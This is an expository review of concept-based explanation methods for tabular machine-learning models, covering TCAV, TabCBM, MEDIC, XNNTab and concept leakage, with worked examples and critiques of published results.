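A condition such as "age under 25" picks out a set of rows in a table. *TaBIIC2* (2026), which presents a tool for building concept hierarchies from tables, distinguishes a concept's intension (the restrictions that define it) from its extension (the rows that meet them). Adding "never married" to "age under 25" changes the intension and narrows the extension. Anyone can check whether a row meets a condition, but a model may not treat the rows that meet it differently from the rest. A row also either meets a condition or doesn't, so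 "age under 25" includes someone aged 24 and excludes someone aged 25.

Karolczak and Stefanowski define a concept as a set of value limits on several columns that the model uses as a single unit. One of their examples is financial instability, with an income between $15,000 and $25,000 and debts over $5,000. Such a concept is written like a compound condition but differs in its link to the model's reasoning. Their definition gives this link more weight than whether people recognise the concept immediately. If a model predicted financial risk by combining applicant numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 with times after noon, the ranges would reveal a shortcut that nobody would have thought to call a concept.

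Fixed limits cannot neatly express a pattern such as "debts above half of income", because the limit on debts depends on income. Karolczak and Stefanowski criticise rules and decision trees for approximating complex boundaries with coarse cuts along single columns, but their own definition has the same weakness. They propose no algorithm for finding value-range concepts, and they conclude that no existing tabular architecture can discover generally applicable ones by itself. XNNTab uses rules of a similar form to describe the features a tabular network has learned.

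In TabCBM, a concept is a feature mask, or weighted set of columns, learned during training. Karolczak and Stefanowski object that masks show which columns matter but not which values. For example, a mask on age and working hours could describe students, pensioners, or executives who work 60 hours a week.

### Groups taken from column descriptions

Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, let users form concepts by sorting columns into broad groups, based on the columns' names and descriptions. A small network turns each group into one number, and a polynomial combines the numbers into a prediction. For a dataset of Airbnb listings, Duong and colleagues sorted 126 columns into six groups:

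| Group | Number of columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amenities | 100 | Wifi, kitchen, heating |
| Host | 7 | Response time, host location |
| Reviews | 7 | Cleanliness, communication |
| Location | 5 | City, neighbourhood |
| Property | 4 | Room type, bedrooms |
| Listing | 3 | Minimum nights, instant booking |

Nobody has to label any rows, and the explanations are short. A polynomial with the six numbers, their squares and their products in pairs has 27 terms, while a similar model that treats the columns separately has 8,127. CAT loses little accuracy by grouping the columns. Its lowest error in predicting Airbnb prices was 0.546, against 0.544 for an ordinary neural network and 0.513 for boosted trees. It was slightly more accurate than both at predicting diabetes and reoffending.

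The groups have clear names, but their values are hard to understand. One number has to summarise 100 amenities, and training selects whatever summary helps the prediction. Duong and colleagues report that location values of about −0.58 raise the price, but −0.58 has no meaning outside the model, so a reader must check the original columns to interpret it.

A group can also hide information a reader needs. In the reoffending data, Duong and colleagues put age, sex and race into a single "demographic" group, so the polynomial cannot show whether race affected a prediction. CAT requires training a new model, so it cannot explain one already in use.

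### Categories from fraud experts

Three papers from the fraud-detection company Feedzai use categories from the analysts who review suspicious payments. For *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020), Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues worked with analysts to list patterns such as "suspicious delivery" and "good customer history". Their network, JOEL, predicts 12 of these patterns and uses them to predict fraud, much like a concept bottleneck model.

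JOEL needs a large number of labelled transactions, so Balayan and colleagues used an older system of fraud rules to label them. For example, they linked a rule about customers who had tried several cards in a week to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". With 300 such links, they could label 9.3 million transactions automatically. Three analysts also labelled 1,561 transactions by hand, of which 1,000 were used for further training and 561 for a final test.

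The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the model scores a random transaction with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Concept | Rule-based labels | Analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
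| Average of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

JOEL had learned each concept as the rules defined it, which was barely related to what the analysts meant. For "suspicious items", it tended to rank transactions in the opposite order from the analysts. Further training helped on average but made JOEL worse on four concepts, possibly because the analysts disagreed about what those concepts meant. Even when experts choose a familiar name for a concept, a model may therefore learn something different from what they mean by it.

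Bento and colleagues wanted to use analysts' concepts without giving up boosted trees. Their method, ConceptDistil, trains a separate network to predict six concepts and to imitate the original model's score with a weighted average of those predictions. Analysts labelled 2,643 transactions, and classifiers trained on most of these then labelled the rest of the dataset. For the boosted trees, ConceptDistil had an average concept AUC of 0.76 and a fidelity of 91.4%. Fidelity here is one minus the average absolute difference between the two models' scores, rather than the share of transactions on which they agreed. The scores therefore differed by about 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

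High fidelity is weak evidence that the trees rely on these concepts, because the layers that set the weights take the whole transaction as input. If ConceptDistil predicts 0.9 for one concept and 0.1 for another, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.74, and other weights can give any score between 0.1 and 0.9. The network could therefore match the trees' scores closely using concepts unrelated to their decisions.

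*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) adds a graph of causes and effects between the concepts. In one example, the lack of a good customer history makes suspicious patterns more likely, and a suspicious device contributes most to the fraud score. The method discovers neither the concepts nor the graph, which experts can draw or another algorithm can infer from data. It also assumes that the concepts fully account for the model's score, which Moreira and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The version with the highest fidelity on the fraud data, 99.3%, doesn't test this assumption because it receives the original model's score as an input.

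Bento and colleagues prefer experts' concepts because unsupervised methods can more easily produce meaningless ones. But Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that methods that depend on users' concepts cannot reveal unknown or spurious ones. If a fraud model relied on a quirk of the data, an explanation built from the experts' concepts would still describe its decisions in terms of suspicious emails and deliveries.

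### Testing conditions with TCAV

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, use true-or-false conditions to apply TCAV to tables. The model they explain is TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that works in steps and selects which columns to use at each one. They use the running total of the network's outputs at each step as the activations.

A user writes a condition such as "age under 25". Rows that meet it serve as the examples for the CAV, and the other rows serve as the comparison. The condition sorts the rows automatically, so no one has to label them by hand.

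If there are too few real rows, Pendyala and Choi generate more with CTGAN, a model that learns to produce realistic rows from an existing table. A single generator trained on the whole table can serve every concept, because its output can be sorted by each condition in turn. This is simpler than training one generator on the under-25s and another on everyone else.

#### A table with a known answer

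Pendyala and Choi first tested the method on an artificial table with one million training rows and 100,000 test rows. The label depends only on the signs of columns X₁ and X₂. It is 1 if the signs are opposite and 0 if they are the same. This is an exclusive-or, so neither column predicts the label by itself.

| Condition | Score for class 1 | Score for class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ > 0 and X₂ < 0 | Positive | Negative |
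| X₁ < 0 and X₂ > 0 | Positive | Negative |
| X₁ > 0 and X₂ > 0 | Negative | Positive |
| X₁ < 0 and X₂ < 0 | Negative | Positive |
| X₅ > 0 | Removed | Removed |
| X₁₀ < 0 | Removed | Removed |

The method gave the right answer for all six conditions. For the irrelevant columns, X₅ and X₁₀, the linear classifier did no better than guessing, and a statistical test removed the resulting CAVs.

Pendyala and Choi already knew which combinations to test. A user who tried only "X₁ > 0" might well have found no effect, because a higher X₁ favours class 1 when X₂ is negative and class 0 when X₂ is positive. The method tests only concepts that users supply. Defining concepts by conditions saves users from collecting examples, but they still have to think of the right combination.

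#### Five concepts in the Adult data

Pendyala and Choi tested five conditions on the Adult dataset: age under 25, native country Mexico, sex female, native country India, and a doctorate. The groups are listed from most to least likely to have a low income in the training data, and their TCAV scores followed the same order.

They trained the CAVs on four kinds of rows: TabNet's training data, its test data, rows from CTGAN, and rows made by drawing each column's value uniformly at random. The scores came out in the same order for the first three. With the uniformly sampled rows, the linear classifiers' accuracy varied so much that the CAVs were unreliable.

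Uniform sampling ignores the relationships between columns, so it can produce a row describing a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. TabNet's training data is unlikely to have included rows like this, so the model's activations for them may be erratic. In the artificial table, where the columns are independent, uniform sampling made almost no difference, which supports this explanation.

The matching order on Adult is unlikely to be due to chance, since five concepts can be ordered in 120 ways, but it is still weaker evidence than it seems. The scores could also follow the income pattern if TabNet ignored native country, for example, and relied on education and occupation, which may differ between people from different countries.

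#### Averages instead of counts

The original TCAV score from Kim and colleagues counts positive derivatives. Pendyala and Choi's formula averages the derivatives instead:

score = (sum of S(x) over all inputs in the class) / (number of inputs in the class)

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) calls this version the magnitude TCAV score. In the earlier zebra example, with derivatives of 1.40, 1.00, 0.06 and −1.00, the original score is 0.75 and the average is 0.365.

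Averaging largely avoids the instability of derivatives near zero. Changing 0.06 to −0.06 lowers the average only to 0.335 but cuts the original score from 0.75 to 0.5. But a single large value can dominate an average. If the last derivative were −3, the average would fall to −0.135 and the original score would stay at 0.75. An average also depends on the scale of the model's output, so scores from two models may not be comparable. Comparing published results requires knowing which version each one uses, because an average of 0 means no overall effect, whereas an original score of 0 means that every derivative is zero or negative.

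#### A measure of fairness

Pendyala and Choi also use TCAV to measure fairness. They train one CAV for women and one for men, and call a classifier fair if the two TCAV scores are equal for every class. A second definition uses the average angle between the CAV and the gradient. They treat an average of 90° as fair because, at that angle, moving along the CAV has no immediate effect on the output.

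They compared these measures with demographic parity, which requires a model to predict high incomes for the same share of women as of men. They trained several TabNets on versions of Adult with different gaps between the sexes. As the gap approached zero, so did the difference between the TCAV scores. Unlike demographic parity, the scores also show which of the network's steps contribute to a bias.

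However, the two CAVs contain the same information. If both are trained on the same rows, the direction for men is the reverse of the direction for women, so one score is minus the other and they are equal only when both are zero. Opposite effects can also cancel out to give an average of zero. If the derivative is 2 for half of the class and −2 for the other half, the classifier counts as fair even though a shift towards "female" changes its output for every person. The score is therefore safer for locating a known bias than for proving that there is none.

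### Why a CAV for youth picks up more than youth

People under 25 are more likely than older people to be unmarried, live with their parents and work part-time. The linear classifier behind a CAV is trained only to separate the two groups, so it uses any difference in the activations that helps, not only age.

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for youth and one for being unmarried. The under-25s cluster around (0.9, 0.8) and everyone else around (0.1, 0.2). If the boundary lies halfway between the clusters, at right angles to the line that joins them, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Now suppose the rest of the network ignores youth and computes the high-income score as −2 times the second activation. The gradient is (0, −2), and the derivative along the CAV is

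0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2

Youth appears to lower the score, although only marital status affects it. If the analyst compared unmarried under-25s with unmarried older people, the clusters would differ only in the first activation. The CAV would then be (1, 0), and the derivative would be zero.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such CAVs entangled, and warns that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of another. Retraining the CAV with new random rows does not solve the problem, because the new rows contain the same relationships. The realistic rows that made Pendyala and Choi's CAVs reliable also preserve the link between youth and marital status. Uniform sampling would break that link, but it produces rows unlike any in the training data.

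Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how serious this effect can be using simulated images in which they knew how much each concept affected a network's activations. As the correlation between unused concepts and the ones that mattered rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to the unused concepts grew 8 to 12 times as large. In another experiment, they tested a skin-cancer network on images with an artificial microscope mark that was absent from its training images. When the mark was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images, the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance.

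Their method, ICON, considers all the listed concepts and the outcome together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains given the others, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In the simulation, the importance of unused concepts rose by a factor of at most 1.2, and the microscope mark received less than 1%. This assignment could still mislead if the network relied on the weaker of two overlapping concepts.

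ICON should be easier to apply to tables than to images, because a computer can check conditions such as "age under 25" and "never married" for every row without hand-labelling. It can correct only for concepts that someone has listed, but it also reports how much of the variation they leave unexplained. A large unexplained share can mean that the list omits something the network uses, or that the network encodes the listed concepts in a way a linear method cannot capture.

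## Training a tabular model to form its own concepts

A method that starts from a list of concepts misses any that aren't on the list. One way around this is to train a new model that learns its concepts from the table while it learns to predict. Like any concept bottleneck model, it turns each row into a few concept scores and predicts from them, but it needs labels for only some of its concepts, or for none.

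### TabCBM: a mask and a function

Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of neural networks of this kind in *TabCBM*. They call their definition of a tabular concept the first, although Pendyala and Choi had proposed one based on true-or-false conditions a year earlier. TabCBM learns which columns to use, whereas Pendyala and Choi's method leaves that choice to users.

A TabCBM concept consists of a feature mask, which is a set of weights that selects columns, and a learned function that turns a row's values in those columns into a score. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes the concepts as nonlinear functions of correlated subsets of columns. Age, marital status and relationship could form such a subset in the Adult data.

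Concept labels affect what a concept can come to mean. When Koh and colleagues trained both halves of a bottleneck model together, they minimised

λ × concept error + prediction error

where λ sets how much the concept error counts. A concept without labels has no concept error, so only the prediction error and any extra constraints shape it. Prediction error alone is a poor guide. A loan model with one unlabelled concept could make that concept a copy of its own answer, and the explanation would be that it predicts default because it predicts default.

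When only some concepts are labelled, those concepts keep their meaning and the others can capture information the labels leave out. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off in hybrid models, which add unlabelled concepts to a labelled bottleneck. The added concepts improve accuracy when the labelled list is incomplete, but they make the bottleneck harder to interpret.

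Zarlenga and colleagues report that TabCBM matches or beats leading methods on synthetic and real tables, and that it can rediscover known concepts. It also found important concepts in synthetic data modelled on single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. This result suggests that TabCBM can recover planted structure, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on real cells, where the correct concepts are unknown.

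Experts can also improve a prediction by correcting a wrong concept score. In their tutorial *Concept-Based Interpretable Deep Learning*, Zarlenga and Barbiero (2025) point out two limits of such corrections in standard bottleneck models. The model does not retain the correction, so it will later repeat the mistake on the same row, and correcting one concept leaves related concepts unchanged. Unlabelled concepts are also harder to correct, because an expert has to work out what a score means before deciding that it is wrong.

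### Does the score restore the values?

Karolczak and Stefanowski call TabCBM's masks "value-agnostic" because they omit the feature values that make up a concept. Their example of a proper concept is a luxury property, with an area of at least 250 m², within 2 km of the centre and built in 2020 or later. A mask would reduce this to area, distance and year, which would describe a concept of small, old, remote cottages equally well.

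The objection leaves out the second half of the concept, since the score does depend on the values. Suppose two models learn the same mask but different functions:

| Property | Area | Distance | Built | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flat in the centre | 260 m² | 1 km | 2022 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Old cottage in the country | 60 m² | 30 km | 1920 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Suburban house | 120 m² | 10 km | 1990 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

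The scores distinguish the two models, but the masks do not. Model A's concept resembles luxury, while model B's covers two very different kinds of property, perhaps because both sell quickly. Anyone who looked only at the mask and the central flat would call both concepts "luxury".

So the model contains the values but the explanation omits them, and the reader has to recover them by comparing scores across many rows. One chart is enough for two columns, but ten columns with five values each have almost ten million combinations. The objection therefore grows stronger as masks get larger, and a TabCBM explanation should show typical high-scoring and low-scoring rows next to each mask.

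The weights in a mask can also be hard to interpret. If the model multiplies each column by its weight, the function that follows can undo the multiplication, so a column with a weight of 0.1 can have more influence than one with a weight of 0.9. Only a weight of zero has a clear meaning, because it removes the column's influence entirely.

### Offering experts several sets of concepts

Training returns one set of concepts, even when the data support several equally well. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) address this identifiability problem in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* by proposing several sets and letting an expert choose.

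Their bottleneck model uses logistic regression twice, first to compute yes-or-no concepts from the columns and then to predict the label from the concepts. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that samples many settings of the model's weights and draws those that fit the data more often, instead of searching for the single best setting. Each setting gives a version of the model, and they discard the versions that predict poorly. Many of the rest are near-duplicates, so a greedy procedure starts with one at random and keeps adding the version least like any already chosen.

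Brown and colleagues first tried this on an artificial table with two columns, whose rows form six clusters at the corners of a hexagon. A straight line can split the clusters into two groups in 15 ways, and each split is a possible concept. Predicting the label takes at least three of these concepts, and seven combinations work. Among 20 proposals, the greedy procedure found six of the seven when it measured difference by Euclidean distance or by the number of rows on which two versions disagree. It found only one with cosine similarity, and k-means clustering also found one. The choice of distance clearly mattered here for finding whole sets of concepts, although Brown and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference.

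The second test used 2,252 time points from MIMIC-III, a database of health records. The columns held heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. The researchers defined one concept per column, which was true when the measurement passed a clinical threshold. They labelled a time point urgent when at least two concepts were true. The method did not receive the thresholds or the concept labels. When it proposed 20 single concepts, it found four of the five and missed blood pressure, whichever selection procedure the researchers used.

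This was a favourable test because the label depended only on the five concepts. Each concept used only one column, so the result shows that the method can recover thresholds but gives little evidence about combinations of columns. Brown and colleagues report that a correct full set appeared within the first three proposals. This is hard to reconcile with the missing blood pressure concept, unless their sets contained fewer than five concepts.

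An expert who likes one concept can fix it and ask for others that complete the set. On the hexagon, this always found both valid completions. On the health records, fixing respiratory rate recovered only one or two of the other four concepts, fewer than the unrestricted search found.

A concept and its negation can both take up places on the expert's list unless the procedure removes such duplicates. "High heart rate" and "not high heart rate" carry the same information, but they disagree on every row, so a measure based on disagreement treats them as completely different. The study also measured matches with predefined concepts and did not ask clinicians to choose concepts, so we don't know from it whether experts would agree on the best set.

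### Prototype parts: concepts with the values included

Before they objected to TabCBM, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, had presented a network whose concepts do include values. The network, MEDIC, adapts an idea from image classifiers that compare patches of a new picture with stored patches. Its stored patches, called prototype parts, are combinations of value ranges taken from real patients. It processes a patient's record in five steps:

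1. Divide each numerical column into three ranges, roughly low, normal and high, and give each range its own yes-or-no column.
2. Apply a set of masks, each of which selects a few of these yes-or-no columns. The result of each mask is one part of the patient's record.
3. Convert each part into a short list of numbers, its embedding, with a small network that all parts share.
4. Measure the distance from each stored prototype to the patient's closest part.
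5. Predict the outcome from these distances with a linear layer.

The ranges are hard to learn because a sharp boundary gives gradient-based training nothing to follow: a small shift usually changes no patient's range. MEDIC therefore begins with fuzzy ranges. Each range k has a centre μₖ, and a value x belongs to it in proportion to

exp(−(x − μₖ)² / 2σ²)

where σ controls the overlap. Suppose the centres for albumin, a blood protein, are 3, 4 and 5 g/dL and σ is 0.5. An albumin level of 3.6 is then 39% low, 59% normal and 2% high. Moving a centre slightly changes these shares slightly, so training can adjust it. Once training settles, each value goes entirely to the nearest centre, which puts the boundaries at 3.5 and 4.5.

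Training has three stages. The first uses fuzzy ranges and minimises

classification error + λ₁ × (average size of the mask weights) − λ₂ × (average distance between prototypes)

The second term keeps the parts short, and the third keeps the prototypes different from one another. The second stage makes the ranges sharp, turns every mask weight into 0 or 1, and trains the rest of the network a little more. The third stage replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real patient's record and retrains only the final layer. Karolczak and Stefanowski advise starting with λ₁ near 1, λ₂ at zero and many prototypes, such as 64. They then advise lowering λ₁ until the parts have a readable length, ideally fewer than five to seven columns, before raising λ₂.

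They tested MEDIC on three small medical datasets. The scores are geometric means of sensitivity and specificity, so a model cannot score well by ignoring the rarer outcome:

| Dataset | Patients | MEDIC | Boosted trees | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.656 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 158 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
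| Diabetes | 768 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.733 |

These differences are too small to rank the models, given so few patients and no margins of error, but they suggest that the readable structure did not reduce accuracy much on these tables.

#### What the ranges reveal

Some of the learned boundaries for cirrhosis are close to clinical ones. The lowest albumin range ends at 3.70 g/dL, compared with a clinical lower limit of 3.5, and a triglyceride boundary is at 137 mg/dL, compared with a clinical boundary of 150. Karolczak and Stefanowski also count prothrombin time, a measure of clotting, as a match because its boundaries of 10.52 and 10.93 seconds lie within the normal range of 10 to 13. But boundaries inside that range separate patients with normal results from one another, while doctors use the range to tell normal results from abnormal ones.

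For cirrhosis, the network could have used 52 prototypes but used 14 different parts, two of which are identical as printed. A typical part combines bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43, no enlarged liver and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. The longest part has nine conditions.

Several parts include the number of days since the patient was registered. If that count stops when a patient dies, a low number is partly a result of death, and a model that uses it will perform better in testing than it could in a clinic. A reader can spot this suspicious column because the concepts are written out, an advantage Karolczak and Stefanowski claim for value-range concepts in general.

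#### When the patient does not fit the prototype

The paper's worked example is a patient for whom MEDIC predicted death. It lists the five most similar prototypes, and comparing their conditions with the patient's record gives this result:

| Similarity | Conditions the patient meets |
|---|---|
| 0.864 | 4 of 7 |
| 0.846 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.834 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.824 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.798 | 4 of 8 |

(The first row assumes that an enzyme limit printed as 366 should be 3,668, the limit given elsewhere in the paper.)

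All five prototypes require a normal-sized liver, but this patient's liver was enlarged. The paper still lists the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the classification. The second prototype also requires high cholesterol and high copper, and the patient had neither.

The mismatch can occur because MEDIC predicts by comparing embeddings, without checking the printed conditions, and two parts with different values can have similar embeddings. The prototype is a readable description of another patient, so a similarity of 0.846 doesn't mean that this patient meets its conditions. Anyone using such a network should display which conditions the new row meets and treat a high similarity with few matches as unexplained.

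MEDIC's five steps could also be applied to loans, although its published tests are all medical. The network learns its ranges from the data, and the reference norms for laboratory tests served only as a comparison afterwards. In their later paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless describe MEDIC as limited to medicine, saying that it relies on those norms.

### Leakage

A bottleneck model is supposed to predict from its concepts and nothing else. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond what the concept's name implies, and the rest of the model uses it. A small example, with the same either-or rule that Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use, shows how this can happen without any visible error. A lender refuses applicants who have a low income, a high debt or both, and the four cases are equally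 common:

| Low income | High debt | Refused | Model's score for "low income" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the score identifies low income correctly every time, but the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.4 encodes debt. If the final step refuses everyone with a score above 0.25, it gets all four decisions right from the "low income" score alone.

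The fault appears when an expert replaces the scores with the true values, 0 and 1. The second applicant's score falls from 0.4 to 0, and the model now approves a loan it should refuse. Accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, even though every replacement was correct.

#### Measuring it

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(c, y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces uncertainty about the label y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

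CTL = I(predicted concept, y)/H(y) − I(true concept, y)/H(y)

with negative results set to zero. In the loan example, true low income removes 38% of the uncertainty about refusal and the model's score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-based measure and find that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it, with boosted trees the most reliable.

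Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottleneck models on an artificial table. One predicted the concepts with 99.3% accuracy and the label with 99.0%, while the other, which leaked more, scored slightly higher, at 99.5% and 99.1%. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with true ones, the first model matched a predictor trained on true concepts, but the leakier model fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *CBM-Bench* has since adopted CTL as its leakage measure.

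A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four bottleneck designs trained on discovered concepts, with one training run per design. The scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.108, but the lowest-scoring design predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so training did not push its concepts to leak.

#### Causes and a partial cure

Concept scores often carry hidden information because the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model can learn to encode that information in the score for grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also alters the information about spread, which changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

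Graded scores make leakage easier, because a number between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. The usual fix is a hard bottleneck, which trains the concept predictor separately and rounds its scores to 0 or 1 before the final step. Rounding lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, because the leaked information was improving the predictions. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its bottleneck can substantially reduce its performance on the task. Leakage may be harmless to someone who needs only accuracy, but it matters to anyone who reads the concepts as reasons or plans to correct them.

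#### Why unlabelled concepts hide it

CTL subtracts the information that the true concept gives about the label. It can't be computed for an unlabelled concept, which has no true value. Expert corrections can't be used to test such a concept either, because the expert has no true value to correct it to.

Unlabelled concepts are also the most prone to leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage grew as they lowered λ, the weight on concept error, and training a concept without labels is equivalent to setting λ to zero.

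Naming the concept after training can hide the problem. Suppose the "low income" score had come from a model trained without concept labels. An analyst who inspects the highest-scoring rows will find only people with low incomes and choose that name, but will miss the information about debt among the low scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an image example in which a concept named "young" carries the name of a basketball team and helps the model predict "male".

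With tables, unlike photographs, analysts can write a named concept as a condition, such as income below $25,000, and a computer can evaluate it for every row. This supplies the missing true values, so analysts can calculate CTL and replace the scores with the true values to see whether accuracy falls. A large CTL means that the name is incomplete or wrong, but doesn't show which. A simpler check is to round the scores and measure the lost accuracy, which would be 25 points in the loan example. Rounding cannot detect a wrongly named concept whose scores are already close to 0 or 1.

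### Training a new model or explaining an existing one

A model trained to form its own concepts cannot explain the decisions of a different model already in use, so training one makes sense only when an organisation can choose which model to use.

Zarlenga and Barbiero argue for self-explaining models because a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, which adds a second source of error to the model's own mistakes. The argument is strong when concepts have labels and the bottleneck is hard. It is much weaker for unlabelled concepts. The bottleneck still guarantees that the prediction passes through a few scores, but someone has to interpret those scores after training, and that interpretation can be wrong too.

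Experts can now correct concepts in models without a bottleneck too. Zarlenga and Barbiero describe a method that trains a probe to predict concepts from an existing network's activations. When an expert corrects a concept, the method searches for activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the corrected concept, then runs the rest of the network on them. This requires rows with concept labels and a model that has activations, so it does not help with boosted trees.

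Training a tabular bottleneck model therefore makes most sense when an organisation has labels for a few important concepts and the model predicts about as well as boosted trees on the organisation's data. An organisation with no labels and a neural network that already works gains less from retraining, because it would have to interpret unnamed concepts either way.

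## Decomposing a tabular network's hidden layer and describing the parts with rules

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary neural network already trained on tabular data. The autoencoder finds concepts in the network, and the method describes each one with a rule such as "age at most 20 and at most 24 hours of work a week". It needs no concept labels and changes only the network's final step.

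### Turning a hidden layer into a weighted sum

Training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network. For the Adult data, its hidden layers have 100, 64 and 32 units. A linear output layer with weights W turns the last hidden layer's activations, h, into class scores.
2. Fit an SAE to h. For Adult it has 64 features, twice the number of activations. The encoder and decoder share one table of weights, M, so the feature strengths are z = ReLU(Mh + b) and the rebuilt activations are Mᵀz.
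3. Freeze everything except the output layer, and retrain W to predict from the rebuilt activations.
4. Merge the two linear layers. The class scores are WMᵀz, so a single table of weights, W′ = WMᵀ, produces them directly from the feature strengths.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the output weights for "high income" are (2, −1), the merged weights are (2, −1, 0.4), because 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. For a row with feature strengths (1, 0, 0.5), the rebuilt activations are (1.3, 0.4). The row's score is 2.2 whether we apply the old weights to the rebuilt activations or the merged weights to the feature strengths.

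The contributions therefore add up to the score the model uses. In Kůr and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet50, the contributions added up to a rebuilt score that differed from the original. XNNTab has no such gap because it replaces the original model with one that predicts from rebuilt activations, so it explains the new model rather than the network from step 1. Anyone who has to explain the old network's decisions would need to check how often the two models agree.

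Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven public datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones:

| Dataset | XNNTab | Plain network | XGBoost | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Credit (loan risk) | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 |
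| Spambase (email) | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 |
| Gesture (phases of movement) | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 |
| Car (car ratings) | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

The SAE barely reduces accuracy, since XNNTab stays within 0.01 of the plain network on every dataset. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, does better on six of the seven datasets, most clearly on Covertype.

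XNNTab's advantage over the decision tree is less clear, because the tree's rules determine its predictions exactly. XNNTab scores much higher than the tree on Gesture but only 0.008 higher on Adult. However, Elhadri and colleagues allowed trees up to 20 levels deep, and a tree of that size is hard to read.

### From features to rules

Each feature starts out as an unnamed number. To describe it, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training rows that activate it strongly, label them 1 and label all other rows 0. They then run Skope-rules, a program that learns short rules for picking out the rows labelled 1. Two numbers measure how well a rule fits:

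precision = (rows that meet the rule and strongly activate the feature) / (all rows that meet the rule)

recall = (rows that meet the rule and strongly activate the feature) / (all rows that strongly activate the feature)

They set the minimum precision to 1.0 and the minimum recall to 0.2, and keep the rule with the highest recall. A precision of 1.0 means that every training row that meets the rule strongly activates the feature, but many rows that don't meet the rule may also strongly activate it. If the recall is 0.24, the rule does not cover 76% of the strongly activating rows.

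Requiring perfect precision also favours narrow rules. If 5,000 rows meet a simple rule and one of them does not activate the feature strongly, the rule's precision is 0.9998. The program then has to add a condition that excludes that row, even if the simple rule would be more informative.

Elhadri and colleagues found that no single cut-off for "strong" activation gave every feature a rule, because some features rarely or never activate. They therefore try five cut-offs, from 90% down to 50%, and keep the one that gives the most features a rule, using average recall to break ties. This search selects the definition of strong activation that is easiest to describe, which need not be the one that matters most for predictions.

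The paper calls these settings the "top-p activations", which leaves unclear what the percentages are measured against. They cannot be percentages of all rows, because every feature would then have the same number of rows, and the sets for Adult range from 152 to 15,294 rows. Anyone who reimplements the method has to decide whether to measure the percentage against a feature's maximum strength or in some other way.

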